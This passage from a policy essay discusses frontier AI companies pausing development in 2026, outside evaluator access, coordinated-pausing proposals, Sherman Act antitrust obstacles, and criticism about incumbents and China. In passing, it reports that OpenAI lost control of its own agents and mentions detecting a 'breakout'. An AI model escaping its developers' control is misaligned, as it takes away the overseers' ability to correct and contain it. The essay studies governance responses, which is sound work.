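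Its rivals did not publicly join the pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the second pause. Anthropic was therefore still competing for customers, but the release doesn't show what it was training that week. OpenAI also kept competing, announcing a long list of new products at its developer conference on 29 September, while the pause was still in force. No company had promised to match the pause, so none broke a pledge.

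In prisoner's dilemma terms, OpenAI accepted S, the payoff for holding back alone. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the "real competitive cost" on 30 November and complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. But a company that has just lost control of its own agents has good reason to pause regardless of what its rivals do. The pauses show that OpenAI took its own failures seriously enough to lose some time over them, but they provide almost no evidence about whether OpenAI and its rivals would wait for each other.

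Anthropic's embedded evaluators are more directly relevant to whether others could detect a breach. By mid-October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still may not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

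These terms followed a dispute in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought a good deal of control over what evaluators could publish, because facts that matter for judging a risk may also be trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict in arms inspections, where the secrets had to be kept from military enemies rather than competitors. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the access but thinks it falls short of the employee-like access that the companies promised. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which limits how much a suspicious rival would trust a clean report.

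On 30 November Anthropic announced steps that involve greater sacrifices. It has put off the first large stage of training for its next model from November to at least January. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later ones more capable. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, it has also held back full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. Amodei concedes that continuing smaller-scale research will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

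Rivals can check very little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that the company alone decides when it is satisfied. Anthropic also decides what counts as capability research, which the 14-day rule covers, and what counts as safety research, which the rule exempts. Its new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, had come out on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

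The best outside evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, in which it told investors that it had put off training a new base model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble without any rival having to act. The penalty would be for lying about a delay, and it would not stop the company from ending one. OpenAI, which has postponed its own listing, has made no such filing.

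The 14-day wait is also short. If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, its newest model would be unavailable for capability research about 12 per cent of the time. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which at the same pace would cover between half and three-quarters of the time. The difference roughly indicates how much more restraint Anthropic would accept if other developers had to do the same.

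### A rule for pausing together

Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish OpenAI's own figures. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they did not say what the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Pachocki, who had raised the idea, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

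Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had filled in more of the details in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which Felstead treats as the most developed proposal for a pause. Their scheme starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. If tests show that company A's model can help a novice build a biological weapon, A stops further work on the model and notifies its competitors, B and C, which pause development of similar models. The developers then investigate the capability and put safeguards in place. They resume work only when their models meet safety thresholds they defined beforehand.

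Because everyone stops, A does not fall behind by reporting its own failure, so it has less reason to hide one. Tying the pause to a test also specifies when it starts and ends, which a general promise to slow down does not. The burden falls on B and C, which must stop because of a fault in someone else's model, and each would like to show that its own models are not really similar. A company that is behind may even welcome an alarm that halts the leader. Disclosing that a capability exists also shows competitors that it is within reach, which could greatly help a company willing to cheat.

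Alaga and Schuett describe several versions, which differ in what makes the other companies pause. Each company could decide for itself under public pressure, the companies could sign a contract with one another, or each could sign separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. A government could also make the scheme compulsory. Based on the argument in earlier sections, the contract and the shared auditor should hold better than public pressure, because both spell out the duty and let others see whether a company has met it.

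### Why antitrust law favours separate pauses

American law, however, may prohibit a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, under a standard called the rule of reason, but they condemn a few types outright as illegal per se, including bare agreements among competitors to limit output. A court could well put a joint pause in that class, because it is an agreement among competitors not to develop or sell something.

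A company that pauses on its own runs little risk under Section 1 because it has made no agreement with anyone, while companies that sign a contract to pause run the most. Felstead considers the shared auditor easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still suppress another's output. He notes that the features that would make a pause work (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating) would also prove in court that an agreement existed. Companies that jointly cut off a cheater may also face a claim that they organised an illegal boycott.

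A good motive may not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree to pause. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition led to unsafe buildings. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward pauses in AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale. But a company's lawyers must also consider the years of litigation before a court decides. Private plaintiffs can claim triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

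Altman and Amodei disagreed in September about how much antitrust law hinders coordination. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver. OpenAI had asked lawmakers whether a coordinated pause would break the law, yet Altman answered that companies need not wait for an exemption before starting, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine mal* (2026). Both can be right, because each company can bring in evaluators and write safety cases by itself, whereas an agreement to limit the pace of development is the sort the Sherman Act covers. Holland & Knight advise that a court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down collectively.

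Companies already cooperate within those bounds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how six of them, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, share some safety information through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators kept them from testing unreleased models, which matter most for detecting a breakout.

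The president's approval would not remove the antitrust risk. Oil companies accused of fixing prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme. In the Socony-Vacuum case of 1940, the Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity. The signers of the White House accord therefore face less legal risk if their regular meetings cover safety practices but not release dates. In April 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, promised to crack down on unlawful collaboration but was open to "nuanced new approaches to a new problem", as Semafor reported in *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

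The available remedies differ in how much they would protect:

| Remedy | What it would do | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| New guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission | Tell companies which joint safety measures the agencies would judge under the rule of reason | Suits by states and private plaintiffs |
| A business review by the Justice Department | State the department's view of one specific plan | The same suits, and any plan the companies later change |
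| An exemption like the 2015 one for sharing information on cyber threats | Let companies exchange warnings and safety research | The pause itself |
| An amended National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Allow limits on output that companies can tie to a specific danger, for a limited time | Pauses with a vaguer purpose |
| A law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds | Remove most of the problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Little under antitrust law |

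The research act already treats joint research more leniently and limits damages to the actual loss, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it narrowly, so that companies could not use safety to disguise ordinary collusion. The last remedy is the cleanest but the least likely to come soon, and a pause of that kind would no longer be self-enforcing.

### Foundation, cover for incumbents or gift to China

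Amodei (2026) argues for voluntary steps on the grounds that other companies will copy them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* recalls that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and that those companies then took more interest in the practice. Events since September give this some support. Within days of Anthropic's promise to take in evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise, and by the end of the month the heads of four more companies had signed up to outside audits. Such practices also build up staff, methods and records that a later treaty or law could use. But companies have so far copied the less demanding steps, and by early December none had publicly matched Anthropic's delay in training.

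Amodei himself doesn't think imitation is enough. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to set limits on speed. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules.

Others think the leading companies are writing rules that suit themselves. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, told NPR (2023) that established firms could "game" the first White House pledges "to benefit them" while newcomers had no say. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected in September 2026 to a few powerful companies in one country setting limits for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver". Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when it proposed slowing it down. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution argues that outside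 audits will remain under the companies' control until the companies make their measures firm and public.

Whether a safety measure favors incumbents depends on the measure. Audits and board committees tend to protect them, because the expense is modest for a company worth a trillion dollars and serious for a start-up. A delay in the leader's own training has the opposite effect, because it gives smaller rivals time to catch up. On the night of the September essay, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". They have since met the challenge in part, with OpenAI's 11 days and Anthropic's six weeks or more.

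The Trump administration's larger objection concerns China. It has favoured light regulation so that American developers stay ahead, and its allies argue that a slowdown would let a less scrupulous adversary catch up. Amodei accepts that premise. He wrote that pacing among democracies can't exceed the lead that American companies hold, or Chinese projects will pull ahead, and he combines pacing with tighter controls on chip exports. If the American lead is about six months, as the MIRI team estimated in 2025, a year-long pause would exceed it, while Anthropic's six-week pause would use up roughly a quarter of it. The quarter figure overstates the loss, since other American companies kept going and Anthropic halted only part of its work.

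In China, the same essay looked like an attempt to keep the country behind. The Global Times, a state newspaper, described it as a bid to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The export controls give that reading some basis. They may give American companies time to slow down, but they also make it harder to present pacing to Beijing as mutual restraint.
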